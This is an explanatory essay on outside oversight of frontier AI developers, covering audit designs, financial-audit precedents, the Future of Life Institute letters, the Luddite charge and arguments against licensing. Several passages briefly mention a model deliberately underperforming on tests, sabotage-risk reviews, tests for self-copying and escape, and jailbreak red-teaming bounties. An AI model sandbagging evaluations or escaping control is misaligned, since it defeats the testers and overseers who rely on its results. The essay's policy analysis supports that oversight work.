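# Outside oversight of AI developers: what the AI-safety community has asked for since 2015, and who has resisted it

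## What outside oversight means and who has asked for it

Outside oversight of AI developers means any check on a company that builds AI by people the company neither employs nor controls, whether a government, a private auditor, a nonprofit or the public. Researchers who fear severe harm from advanced AI have asked for it since about 2015. They began with open letters and later proposed audit designs, government testing institutes and state laws. Most recently, six companies promised the White House they would hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Opponents have fought many of these efforts, some because they think the dangers are exaggerated and others because they expect the checks to do more harm than the AI.

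Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. Laws tend to use a cruder measure that is easier to administer, the amount of computation used in training, and commonly set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind qualify under either definition, but a firm that only builds a product on another company's model does not.

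### Why the companies' claims are hard to check

Most frontier developers keep their models' weights, the very large sets of numbers at the core of the models, on computers they control. Customers send in text and get text back. The training data, internal test results and staff logs of what went wrong also stay inside the company. Someone who doubts a developer's claim that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen can test the public product, but this provides little evidence about the claim. The company may use its riskiest systems only internally, or offer versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers. A sufficiently capable model might also deliberately do badly on a test, and testers may not find the worst behaviour the model is capable of.

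There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model's safeguards work would help people break them. Brundage and colleagues therefore doubt that publication alone can ever be enough, and propose that auditors read the confidential material under contract and publish their conclusions, much as accountants do.

At the start of 2026 outsiders seldom had anything like that access. Most evaluators saw what an ordinary customer saw. A few could test a model before its release, usually for a few weeks at most and sometimes for days, and they rarely if ever saw training data or the model's internal workings. Developers sometimes changed a model in the middle of a test. Confidential contracts, negotiated one at a time, set the terms. Several of the people who wrote this account work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that evaluate models and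 could expect more work if audits became normal, but they are also among the few people who have tried to do the job. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review from April 2026, similarly reports little consensus on how outside assessments should work, what they should cover, or what should happen to the results. Access has since widened at some companies, which have agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to that of its own risk staff.

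### Kinds of oversight

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, the British and American government institutes for AI testing examined models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. An audit checks whether the company meets a stated standard or keeps its own rules. When Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 models, METR reviewed the company's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first real audits of a frontier developer, though at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

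Companies cannot decline government inspection, because it is backed by law. Food regulators, for example, take random samples of milk along the supply chain without needing the dairy's consent. The government institutes' pre-release tests, by contrast, were voluntary for developers. Inspection can also become less independent over time. The US aviation regulator delegated so much work to Boeing that the company itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX, and 39% of the Boeing employees assigned to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. Two crashes of the aircraft killed 346 people.

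Public disclosure requires no outside checker. Developers publish a "system card" with a new model, describing its behaviour, its risks and the tests it went through, and readers judge it for themselves. Investigation after an incident works back from the damage to its causes. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, traced the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 both to the reactor's design and to violations of operating rules.

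### Five questions, and how a financial audit answers them

Any of these checks can be strong or empty depending on its terms. Five questions bring the terms out:

1. Who chooses the checker?
2. Who pays?
3. What may the checker see?
4. May the checker publish the findings?
5. What follows from a bad finding?

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) applies a related test, asking whether an evaluator can choose what to examine, run the evaluation, publish the results and keep going, all without anyone else's approval. One of its cases, Kenya's AI Safety Institute, illustrates the difference between taking part in an evaluation and being able to carry one out. The institute took part in a 2025 international testing exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili, and are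 listed as co-authors of the report, but no document shows Kenya running a model.

Financial auditing has had the longest time to work out its rules. The managers of a company listed on an American stock exchange prepare its accounts, and an outside accounting firm examines them. In *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, told the exchanges to bar any company that lets its managers pick the auditor. A committee of independent directors must appoint the auditor, set its fee and supervise its work, and the company pays the fee. The SEC's *All About Auditors* (2002) explains that the auditor may inspect books and records, observe procedures and make inquiries. The auditor's opinion appears in the company's annual report. If the auditor cannot conclude that the accounts are fair, it must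 make the company change them or decline to issue the standard report, and investors and lenders can see that it declined.

The weak point of financial auditing is that the client pays the auditor. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was checking work it had helped to design, for a client it had a financial reason not to annoy. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which introduced the rule on audit committees. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. According to PCAOB guidance for 2026, its inspectors see the auditor's files and the client's public statements but have no direct access to the client's books.

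Economists have measured how much it matters who pays the auditor, though in a different industry. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The trial covered 473 industrial plants, according to 3ie, an organisation that supports impact evaluations. Some 240 of them kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent agencies recheck a random share of their reports. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. Auditors under the old system systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants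 cut their pollution.

The trial is about as good as evidence on auditing gets, but it changed the choice of auditor, the payment and the rechecking together, so its results don't cleanly separate their effects. A second inspector can also remeasure a chimney's emissions far more easily than a model's tendency to deceive. Still, the result supports what *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends for AI: a regulator or accreditation body that picks the auditor, or a central fund that pays the auditor, with a board like the PCAOB overseeing them.

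The PCAOB itself has since come under attack. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget. In August 2026 the board's reports on the four largest accounting firms showed serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits it had inspected, down from 20% a year earlier. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) suggests that a softer regulator may explain the drop, but admits that this is speculation. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit profession, stresses that a deficiency means the auditor had too little evidence, and seldom that the accounts were false: only one of the 312 audits the board reviewed in 2025 led to a corrected financial statement. Because the law keeps the inspection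 process confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the audits improved or the inspectors became more lenient.

Outside testing of frontier models was much weaker at the start of 2026. Developers decided who could test their models, and the tests were paid for by philanthropists and the developers. Contracts determined what evaluators could publish, and it was mostly up to the developer how to respond to a bad finding. Brundage and colleagues warn that an evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one.

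### The AI-safety community

The AI-safety community, a loose network with no membership list, has pressed hardest for external oversight of frontier developers. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) describes people from many countries and professions who worry that AI could end humanity or at least make existing problems worse. Some members build AI for a living, and many joined through effective altruism (EA), a movement that took shape at Oxford and aims to do the most good per dollar or hour.

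AI company employees know the models best, but they answer to their employer. Small independent nonprofits such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio test models from outside. Brundage and colleagues estimate that all dedicated frontier evaluators, including government institutes, have a few hundred full-time staff in total. EA-linked donors have funded much of the nonprofit work. Campaigners for a pause want development to slow or stop, and don't consider testing a substitute. They include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), part of what NPR describes as a cluster of people in Berkeley working on how to keep advanced AI on humanity's side.

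AI-safety specialists also disagree about the movement's record. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 of them the same questions between March 2023 and February 2024 and found no consensus on the movement's mistakes. Some thought it had contributed to a race by supporting the leading companies. Others thought calls for a pause had been unhelpful, or that the field had neglected government policy for too long. Nobody from MIRI took part, so the sample probably understates support for a halt.

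### Why many chose to work with the companies

In 2022, when OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic led the field, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, about why it seems strange for people who think AI might kill everyone to befriend the firms that build it. He asked readers to imagine oil companies and Greenpeace going to the same parties.

Part of Alexander's answer is that people worried about AI safety had founded the companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. OpenAI's founders presented it as a safeguard against dangerous AI, and researchers who left OpenAI started Anthropic as a more cautious alternative. Anthropic had raised $580 million, most of it, Alexander wrote, from effective altruists and their intellectual neighbours, so some of the circle that funded safety research also owned part of a developer.

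The other reasons were strategic. A shaming campaign would do the most harm to the companies that responded to shame, and give the lead to others that cared less. Alexander illustrated this as a choice between OpenAI reaching superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 and China in 2048, though he admitted he made up the dates. Cooperation also brought money for safety teams and early access to models. The field needed to recruit ordinary AI researchers, and open hostility might turn them into enemies.

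He acknowledged that if nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, delay may be the best hope, and that regulation has stopped industries before, citing genetically modified crops in Europe and nuclear power in the United States. But he found the case for turning on the companies "pretty slim". His argument depended heavily on which companies were ahead at the time and how sincere they were, and even then he expected Anthropic to drift from its founding purpose. He also left out a serious problem for oversight. A company can withdraw access that it grants out of goodwill, and an evaluator who knows this is in roughly Arthur Andersen's position, even if no money changes hands.

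### The other camps

Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) reported that everyone claimed to support "AI safety" but meant different things by it. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, on Schneier on Security, distinguishes people worried about far-off catastrophe, people alarmed by what chatbots and fake videos do now, and people motivated by profit or national security. McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) finds many competing voices.

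Critics who focus on AI's present harms, among them the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, worry about discrimination, surveillance and the power of large firms. Many regard talk of extinction as a distraction from these problems. Despite that disagreement, they are closer to the AI-safety community on oversight than they might appear, since academics and interest groups were auditing algorithms well before anyone audited a frontier developer.

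Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. Their best argument is moral. If AI will cure diseases, each year of delay means more deaths, and the people who die waiting count as much as the victims of an accident. Prospect describes this as a debt to future generations and quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" condemns the fearful for a "nihilistic wish" for more suffering and death.

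Advocates of open-source AI want developers to publish model weights so that anyone can use, study and change them. They have some grounds for saying that publication is itself a form of outside scrutiny. They also fear rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Brundage and colleagues limit their own scheme to models with unpublished weights, and they concede that the cost of an audit might keep some startups from launching a product.

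The fear here is regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. Fortune (2023) quotes Andreessen's warning of a "cartel of government-blessed A.I. vendors" sheltered from new competitors. Alexander had in fact written a year earlier that rules allowing only three big companies to research human-level AI, slowly and carefully, would satisfy safety advocates and delight the companies, and that he would accept them despite his libertarian objections.

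Outside testing has wide official approval in principle. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' association, endorses third-party assessment "where appropriate" to complement the companies' internal work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which joins nine countries and the European Union, calls outside evaluators "crucial", chiefly because they help people trust and adopt AI. Neither phrase commits developers to accept evaluators they did not choose or to act on findings they dislike.

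### Three pressures

Supporters of outside oversight complain of pressures against it, including defunding and deregulation. Defunding happens when governments cut the budgets of the public bodies that test AI, or when donors give less to the nonprofits. Deregulation can mean repealing rules, weakening bills before they pass, or preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same matter.

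The third is the charge that safety advocates are Luddites, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, or "doomers", who see catastrophe in every advance. Frazier counts the AI-safety community among the many people who have warned against new technology, including the printing press, radio and television, and notes that some of those people turned out to be right.

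## The open letters of 2015 and 2023 and the charge of Luddism

Opponents called AI-safety advocates Luddites years before most of those advocates asked for outside inspection of AI companies. The quarrel began with an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from new technology since 2014. More than 70 researchers had signed it by 11 January 2015, including the founders of CSER, a research centre on existential risk, according to the centre's notice *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The total later passed 11,000.

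The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) don't seem to have been opposed to technology. They included all three founders of DeepMind, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Jen-Hsun Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and several staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also signed. They wrote that AI might help to end disease and poverty, and recommended more research on making it reliable and beneficial, saying that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They asked for no regulator, no audit and no limit on what a company could build. Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for a research programme (Galef, *January 2015 Newsletter*, 2015).

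FLI came slightly closer to the subject of outside checks in January 2017, when it brought researchers from universities and companies to a conference at Asilomar, California, to agree on principles for AI. FLI surveyed the participants beforehand, drew up a list from their answers, and kept a point only if 90% of the scientists present accepted it, according to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*.

The final version of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has 23 principles, and the word "auditable" occurs only in Principle 8, under which autonomous systems that take part in judicial decisions should give an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. A few others come close to this idea. Under Principle 6, AI systems should be safe "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible", but it doesn't specify who would verify this. Principle 22 would put AI that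 improves or copies itself under "strict safety and control measures", without specifying whose. Principle 5 relies on self-restraint, with developers cooperating so that none of them cuts corners.

Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had signed the 2015 letter, noticed the gap at once. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) called the two transparency principles "much too narrow" because they cover only courtrooms and accidents, while advanced AI would change everyone's life. The 90% rule probably explains some of the vagueness, since company researchers were voting and a proposal to send inspectors into their employers' offices would have had trouble passing.

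### The Luddite Award

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, held an annual public vote for the worst anti-technology idea. ITIF (2015) described "neo-Luddites" as people who want to foil technological progress and seek a world largely free of risk and uncontrolled change. Its ten nominees in December 2015 included "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, campaigners against autonomous weapons, states that restricted automatic licence-plate readers, and the paper industry. In January 2016, ITIF (2016) announced that the "alarmists", who were on the same side as the 2015 signatories, had won with 27% of the vote.

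ITIF had two reasons. It thought worry was premature because full autonomy was "a long, long way off", if it was possible at all (quoted in IBTimes UK). It also thought the worry was harmful, because frightened voters and politicians would support less research and slower adoption, and society would lose the productivity and higher wages that AI could bring. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, called Musk and Hawking pioneers and did not claim that either was personally a Luddite, but he complained that talk of "summoning the demon", Musk's phrase, gave comfort to Luddites.

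The disagreement was smaller than the award suggested. Earlier in 2015, ITIF had held a debate with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to ITIF's own account, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), Atkinson agreed that people should already be working on safety precautions. He objected to dwelling on doomsday because he feared it would cut off funding or provoke a backlash.

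Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, FLI's president, replied on Christmas Eve in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (Russell and Tegmark, 2015). They pointed out that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, founders of computer science and control theory, had also warned about machines more capable than people. If Turing, Wiener, Bill Gates and Musk were all Luddites, they argued, the word had lost its meaning. They compared themselves to the biologists and chemists who supported bans on biological and chemical weapons without harming their own fields. They said the hardest safety questions might take decades to answer, so work should start early even if the danger is remote. They also denied wanting to slow AI research at all. BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* reported that an editorial in the journal Nature later defended the scientists' "legitimate concerns".

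Atkinson's prediction about money has held up badly. Russell and Tegmark could already cite record investment in AI during two years of loud public worry, including the billion dollars behind OpenAI. Investment might have grown even faster without the warnings, but fear of AI helped OpenAI raise its money.

The historical Luddites had narrower aims than the insult suggests. Binfield (2004), who edited their writings, describes skilled textile workers in the English Midlands and North who, between 1811 and 1817, broke machines that employers were using to cut wages and make inferior cloth. They objected to the hiring of workers who had not served the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. On 1 January 1812 the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire declared that they would destroy frames that made "spurious articles" and frames whose owners paid less than the agreed rates. Their declaration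 (Marxists Internet Archive, *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*) cites a royal charter that they said let them break any machine that made goods deceitfully. Luddites also petitioned and held public protests, according to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. But they threatened informers with death, and some murdered a mill owner. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

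### The letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's next famous letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), did ask for a delay, as well as for inspectors. Dated 22 March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, it called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than that model for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every important developer. If the companies did not agree quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

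During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules that would be "rigorously audited and overseen by independent outside experts". FLI also wanted new regulators for AI, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm, and an "auditing and certification ecosystem". It quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review might at some point be important before training future systems, and said that point had come.

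The 2023 letter required systems that followed the rules to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a severe standard of proof taken from criminal trials. As precedent, a footnote cites an international principle that AI should not pose "unreasonable safety risk", which is much easier to satisfy. A developer might show that a model's risks are reasonable given its benefits and still leave plenty of doubt about whether it is safe. In 2023 nobody had a method for removing that doubt about a large language model, so a strict reading could have turned the six-month pause into an indefinite one.

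Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) made seven recommendations to governments, the first of which was outside audits. An accredited third-party auditor would have to certify general-purpose models that took a lot of computing power to train, and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing, before anyone could deploy them. Auditors would test for things such as help with weapons and unethical behaviour. The developer would have to show that it had reduced the risks and disclose those that remained. Developers would also need a risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of computing power.

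Compared with the Asilomar principles, this was a real proposal for external oversight. A bad finding would have a definite consequence, because an uncertified model would stay off the market. The proposal did not say who would choose the auditor or who would pay, which had mattered so much in the cases of Enron's accountants and Gujarat's pollution auditors.

More than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Many of the experts who signed disagreed with much of it. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, got 37 responses and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that the letter raised. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost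 every line". Respondents signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and their worries included misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power. One thought the letter would give companies "some cover" for being careful. The sample is small and self-selected, but it is enough to show that signing the letter is poor evidence of what a person wanted.

Some people in the AI-safety community thought a six-month pause would be useless or even harmful. Companies would probably need that long to prepare their next large training run anyway. Computer chips would keep getting cheaper during the pause, so developers could make a bigger jump all at once when it ended.

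No company paused. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected them to, and that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom". Russell gave much the same explanation to Fortune (2026), saying he believes the head of every main AI company wants to "disarm", but that one who did so alone would lose ground to competitors and then be thrown out by investors. This is an argument for rules that bind all the companies at once, though it is generous to the executives.

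FLI credited governments with some progress. In *The Pause Letter*, an anniversary post, the institute's director, Aguirre (2024), listed President Biden's order that developers share safety test results, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. He did not show that the letter caused any of these, and the European law was already under way when the letter appeared. He repeated the demand for independent audits and concluded that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside".

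According to reviewers for FLI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). FLI is not a neutral judge, because it has campaigned for a pause for three years.

### Altman's proposal and the extinction statement

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a stronger check on his own company than any American law then provided. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana had invited him to say what rules he would write, and *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI* records his three proposals. A new agency would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away. The government would set tests that a model must pass before release, for instance on whether it could copy itself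 and escape onto other computers. Altman would also "require independent audits" by experts outside the company and the agency, to say whether a model met the standards.

Altman's list overlaps heavily with FLI's but leaves out the pause. It would have had one group write the rules and another check compliance, a separation that most later proposals lacked. He did not say who would hire the auditors.

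Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement's brevity made it easy to agree on. It called for no audit, licence or delay, so a company head could sign without accepting any new duty.

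When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) contrasted with his earlier call for a licensing agency. He may have changed his mind about the risk or about the agency. Supporting a licence may also have carried little risk for him in 2023, when Congress was not close to passing one.

### The case against slowing down or licensing

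In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, Andreessen extends the accelerationists' argument that delay causes deaths. He holds people who slow AI down responsible for the deaths it would have prevented, from car crashes, pandemics and many other causes, and calls this "a form of murder". He also lists "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names used for what he describes as a long campaign against technology.

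There is a serious point about incentives behind the insult. When a new technology kills someone, the public can identify the victim and blame an official, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a cure hadn't arrived two years late. Regulators who respond to blame will therefore tend to be too cautious, and the public won't notice.

The argument depends on how much a pause would reduce the chance of everyone dying. Suppose that AI will save a million lives a year and that a six-month pause delays all of that by six months. The pause would then lead to 500,000 deaths that AI would have prevented. About eight billion people are alive, so the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut that chance by more than 500,000 in eight billion, or one in 16,000. Someone who thinks a pause would reduce the risk by even a tenth of a percentage point should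 accept it. Andreessen considers the idea that AI might decide to kill humanity confused, and would put the reduction at zero. The safety advocates who expected a six-month pause to achieve nothing would reach his conclusion about that pause but reject his view of the danger. Inspection that runs alongside development, and delays it only when it finds a problem, would lead to far fewer such deaths.

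Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher who co-founded the group fast.ai, grants that AI might become extremely powerful and argues that licensing would be disastrous if it did. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and a way to enforce them, possibly through licensing. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google.

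Howard's argument starts from the fact that these models are general-purpose, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that one will never do harm. A rule that a model must be safe before release would therefore keep the model itself from the public. People would get a restricted service such as ChatGPT, while the company's staff kept the full version. If the technology is as powerful as safety advocates fear, those few people would gain an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the government that is supposed to regulate them, and they could widen it by using the model to build the next one. Everyone who wants power would then have a reason to steal the weights, bribe someone for them, or spend the roughly $100 million that Howard thought it would cost to train a rival. The licensing board would become the best possible target for regulatory capture, because it would decide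 who may build the technology.

Howard also thought such rules could not be enforced without intolerable surveillance, since people can pool ordinary gaming computers to train a model. He preferred to regulate risky uses, hold those who cause harm liable, and let as many people as possible study open models and build defences.

This is a much better argument than the Luddite Award, and it counts heavily against licences. Its weak step is Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do nothing until someone uses them. Developers use their models internally before release, and by his own account thieves will go after the weights as soon as they exist. Both dangers arise before any public use that his rules would cover. His argument is also weaker against an auditor who reads a company's files and reports on them than against a board that decides who may compete. Such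 an auditor would reduce the secrecy he complains about. A compulsory certificate like the one FLI proposed is closer to a licence, since open models might never qualify for one.

Business groups made more practical objections to audits. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, collected comments on AI accountability, and its *Required Evaluations* reports that TechNet, a trade association, considered compulsory outside audits premature. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that an audit would cost "hundreds of thousands of dollars". That is less than 1% of the $100 million that Howard gives for training a leading model, but it would hurt a small firm. FLI's proposal covered some small firms because it applied to systems that affect people's rights as well as to the largest models. The complaint that auditors lacked mature methods was fair in 2023 and is still partly fair.

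Critics of AI's present harms opposed the pause letter for a different reason. FLI had cited a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues to support its case. Within days, the four replied that they disagreed with that case. They thought the letter's talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and flooding the public with synthetic text. They also thought it flattered the companies by making their products sound almost magical. Howard quotes another expert's complaint that existential risk "takes the air out of more pressing issues" and puts social pressure on researchers who study them.

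Attention and research money are limited, so the objection has some force. But FLI's policy brief opens with misinformation and discrimination, and many of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed worried mainly about present harms. The critics wanted outside scrutiny too, through a law requiring companies to disclose their training data and how they build their models.

### Pinker and Alexander in 2026

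The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) points out that three years after the 2023 letter "humans are still around" and unemployment in the United States stood at 4.3%. This is a fair reply to anyone who predicted mass unemployment by 2026, but a much weaker one to the letter, which put no date on the harms it raised and proposed a pause only for systems more powerful than GPT-4.

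The psychologist Steven Pinker has a deeper objection. In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, the blogger who had earlier explained why safety advocates befriended AI companies, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined because he considers such debates confrontational and bad for finding the truth. He instead set out four arguments in an open letter, and Alexander replied on 6 October.

Pinker first argues that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people to machines and ends in omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. He argues that such a system can know only what it learns by observation and experiment, so even a very intelligent machine would have to learn slowly.

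Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that he needs no theory of intelligence, only the observation that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3. He argues that if each generation improves on the last, some generation will pass human beings, and that nobody has given a good reason for progress to stop just before that point. He adds that mental abilities correlate in people, rats and other animals, and that the AI systems that translate best also tend to write and forecast best. He also points out that Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two, and doubted in 2023 that AI would "improve exponentially". GPT-4 could do the sum, and in 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

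Alexander clearly has the better argument about forecasts, but a rising trend doesn't refute Pinker's point about experiments. A machine that reasons a thousand times faster than a biologist still has to wait for cells to grow, which could give people time to notice trouble and respond. That delay affects how suddenly a catastrophe could happen more than whether one could happen at all.

The dispute between Pinker and Alexander matters less for external oversight than its intensity suggests, because both views support testing. If abilities are as uneven as Pinker thinks, a model's skill at mathematics doesn't show whether it can help make a pathogen, so someone has to test for that. If Alexander is right about the trend, the tests need to start early and continue with every new model.

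### Opposition, delay and inspection

The charge of Luddism conflates people who oppose a technology, people who want to delay it, and people who want it reviewed independently. None of the letters opposed AI in general. FLI came closest in 2025, when it called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely. More than 130,000 people have signed. The call opposes only one kind of AI, but its conditions might take a very long time to meet, and an accelerationist can reasonably call it a ban.

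Critics are right that the 2023 pause letter asked for delay, a point safety advocates tend to pass over. Russell and Tegmark wrote in 2015 that their goal was not to slow AI research, but in 2023 Tegmark's institute asked the leading companies to stop their largest training runs, and Russell signed. It had become accurate to say that Russell wanted to slow AI down. "Luddite" is still the wrong word for him, because one can want a delay for the sake of the technology's own future. He defended such precautions by pointing to Chernobyl, which "decimated the global nuclear industry" as well as destroying lives.

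A request for inspection alone fits neither description. Altman asked for independent audits while his company was racing to build better models, and the Asilomar participants wanted courts to be able to check a machine's reasoning without wanting fewer machines. The Luddite label fits only in ITIF's broad sense, which also covers states that limit licence-plate readers. Inspection is closer to what the original Luddites said they were doing when they claimed a charter to enforce standards on shoddy stockings, though they appointed themselves as inspectors and broke machines with hammers.

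Inspection can still turn into delay or prohibition, depending on its terms. An auditor who must certify a model before release can hold it up for months, and might never approve it if the standard is safety beyond a reasonable doubt. An auditor who publishes findings while the company carries on causes no delay, but the company may ignore them. Even Howard, who thought licensing could wreck society, would require safety checks and audits before anyone connects an AI system to certain kinds of sensitive infrastructure.

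## The 2020 report on checking developers' claims, and the audit designs that followed

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, 59 researchers examined how an AI company could prove that its claims about its safety work were true (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020). They started from the ethical principles that more than 80 AI organisations had published by then. These principles were not binding, and outsiders usually could not tell whether a company followed them.

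The report grew out of a workshop in April 2019. Miles Brundage and several co-authors worked at OpenAI, and others came from Google, Intel, universities and policy institutes. Some later helped build AI companies or organizations that check them, including Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, and Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" called on developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be judged from evidence. Such claims would help regulators, customers and competitors, since a company that can check whether its rivals take precautions has less reason to cut corners. The report's ten recommendations cover institutions, which shape people's incentives; software, which can reveal the properties of a particular system; and computing hardware. According to the report, verification would not be enough without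 governments to enforce good behaviour.

### Checking a single claim

Suppose a company announces that, before releasing a model, it tested whether the model could help with biological weapons. To fully believe this, an outsider would need to know that the tests took place, that competent people ran them on the version customers now have, and what the results were.

An outside auditor could answer most of these questions. The auditor would sign a confidentiality agreement, read the test plans and results, compare the tested version with the released one and publish a conclusion. The public would then have to trust the auditor instead of the company. Brundage, Avin and colleagues thought the auditor might be a body with government power to punish, a private expert organisation, or one government agency checking another, and that a company's internal auditors might also publish some of their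 results. They admitted that nobody had established methods for auditing AI, doubted that licensing auditors would work in such a varied field, and left open who would pay. They recommended only a task force to research the subject. They also described a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and private bodies compete to design the oversight. They insisted, however, that private audits should add to government regulation and not replace it.

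Red teaming means attacking a system, or an organisation, to find its weaknesses. For this claim, a red team would include biologists who try to get real help from the model, by trickery if plain requests fail. Outsiders learn very little from hearing that a red team took part unless the company also publishes what the team tried, which shows how thorough the search was. Few developers had the necessary expertise at the time, so the 2020 report suggested a community of professionals who would work across companies. It also warned that such a community could create a false sense of security if its red teams all used the same methods.

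In a bounty scheme, a company pays outsiders to find faults, as software companies have long done for security bugs. A bounty can't show that the company ran its own tests, but a successful entry would show that the tests, or the safeguards built after them, had missed something. An unclaimed prize is weak evidence of safety, because few qualified people may have tried. OpenAI ran almost exactly this scheme in July 2025, offering $25,000 for a single prompt that would make its ChatGPT agent answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Entrants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, so the public could learn little from their attempts.

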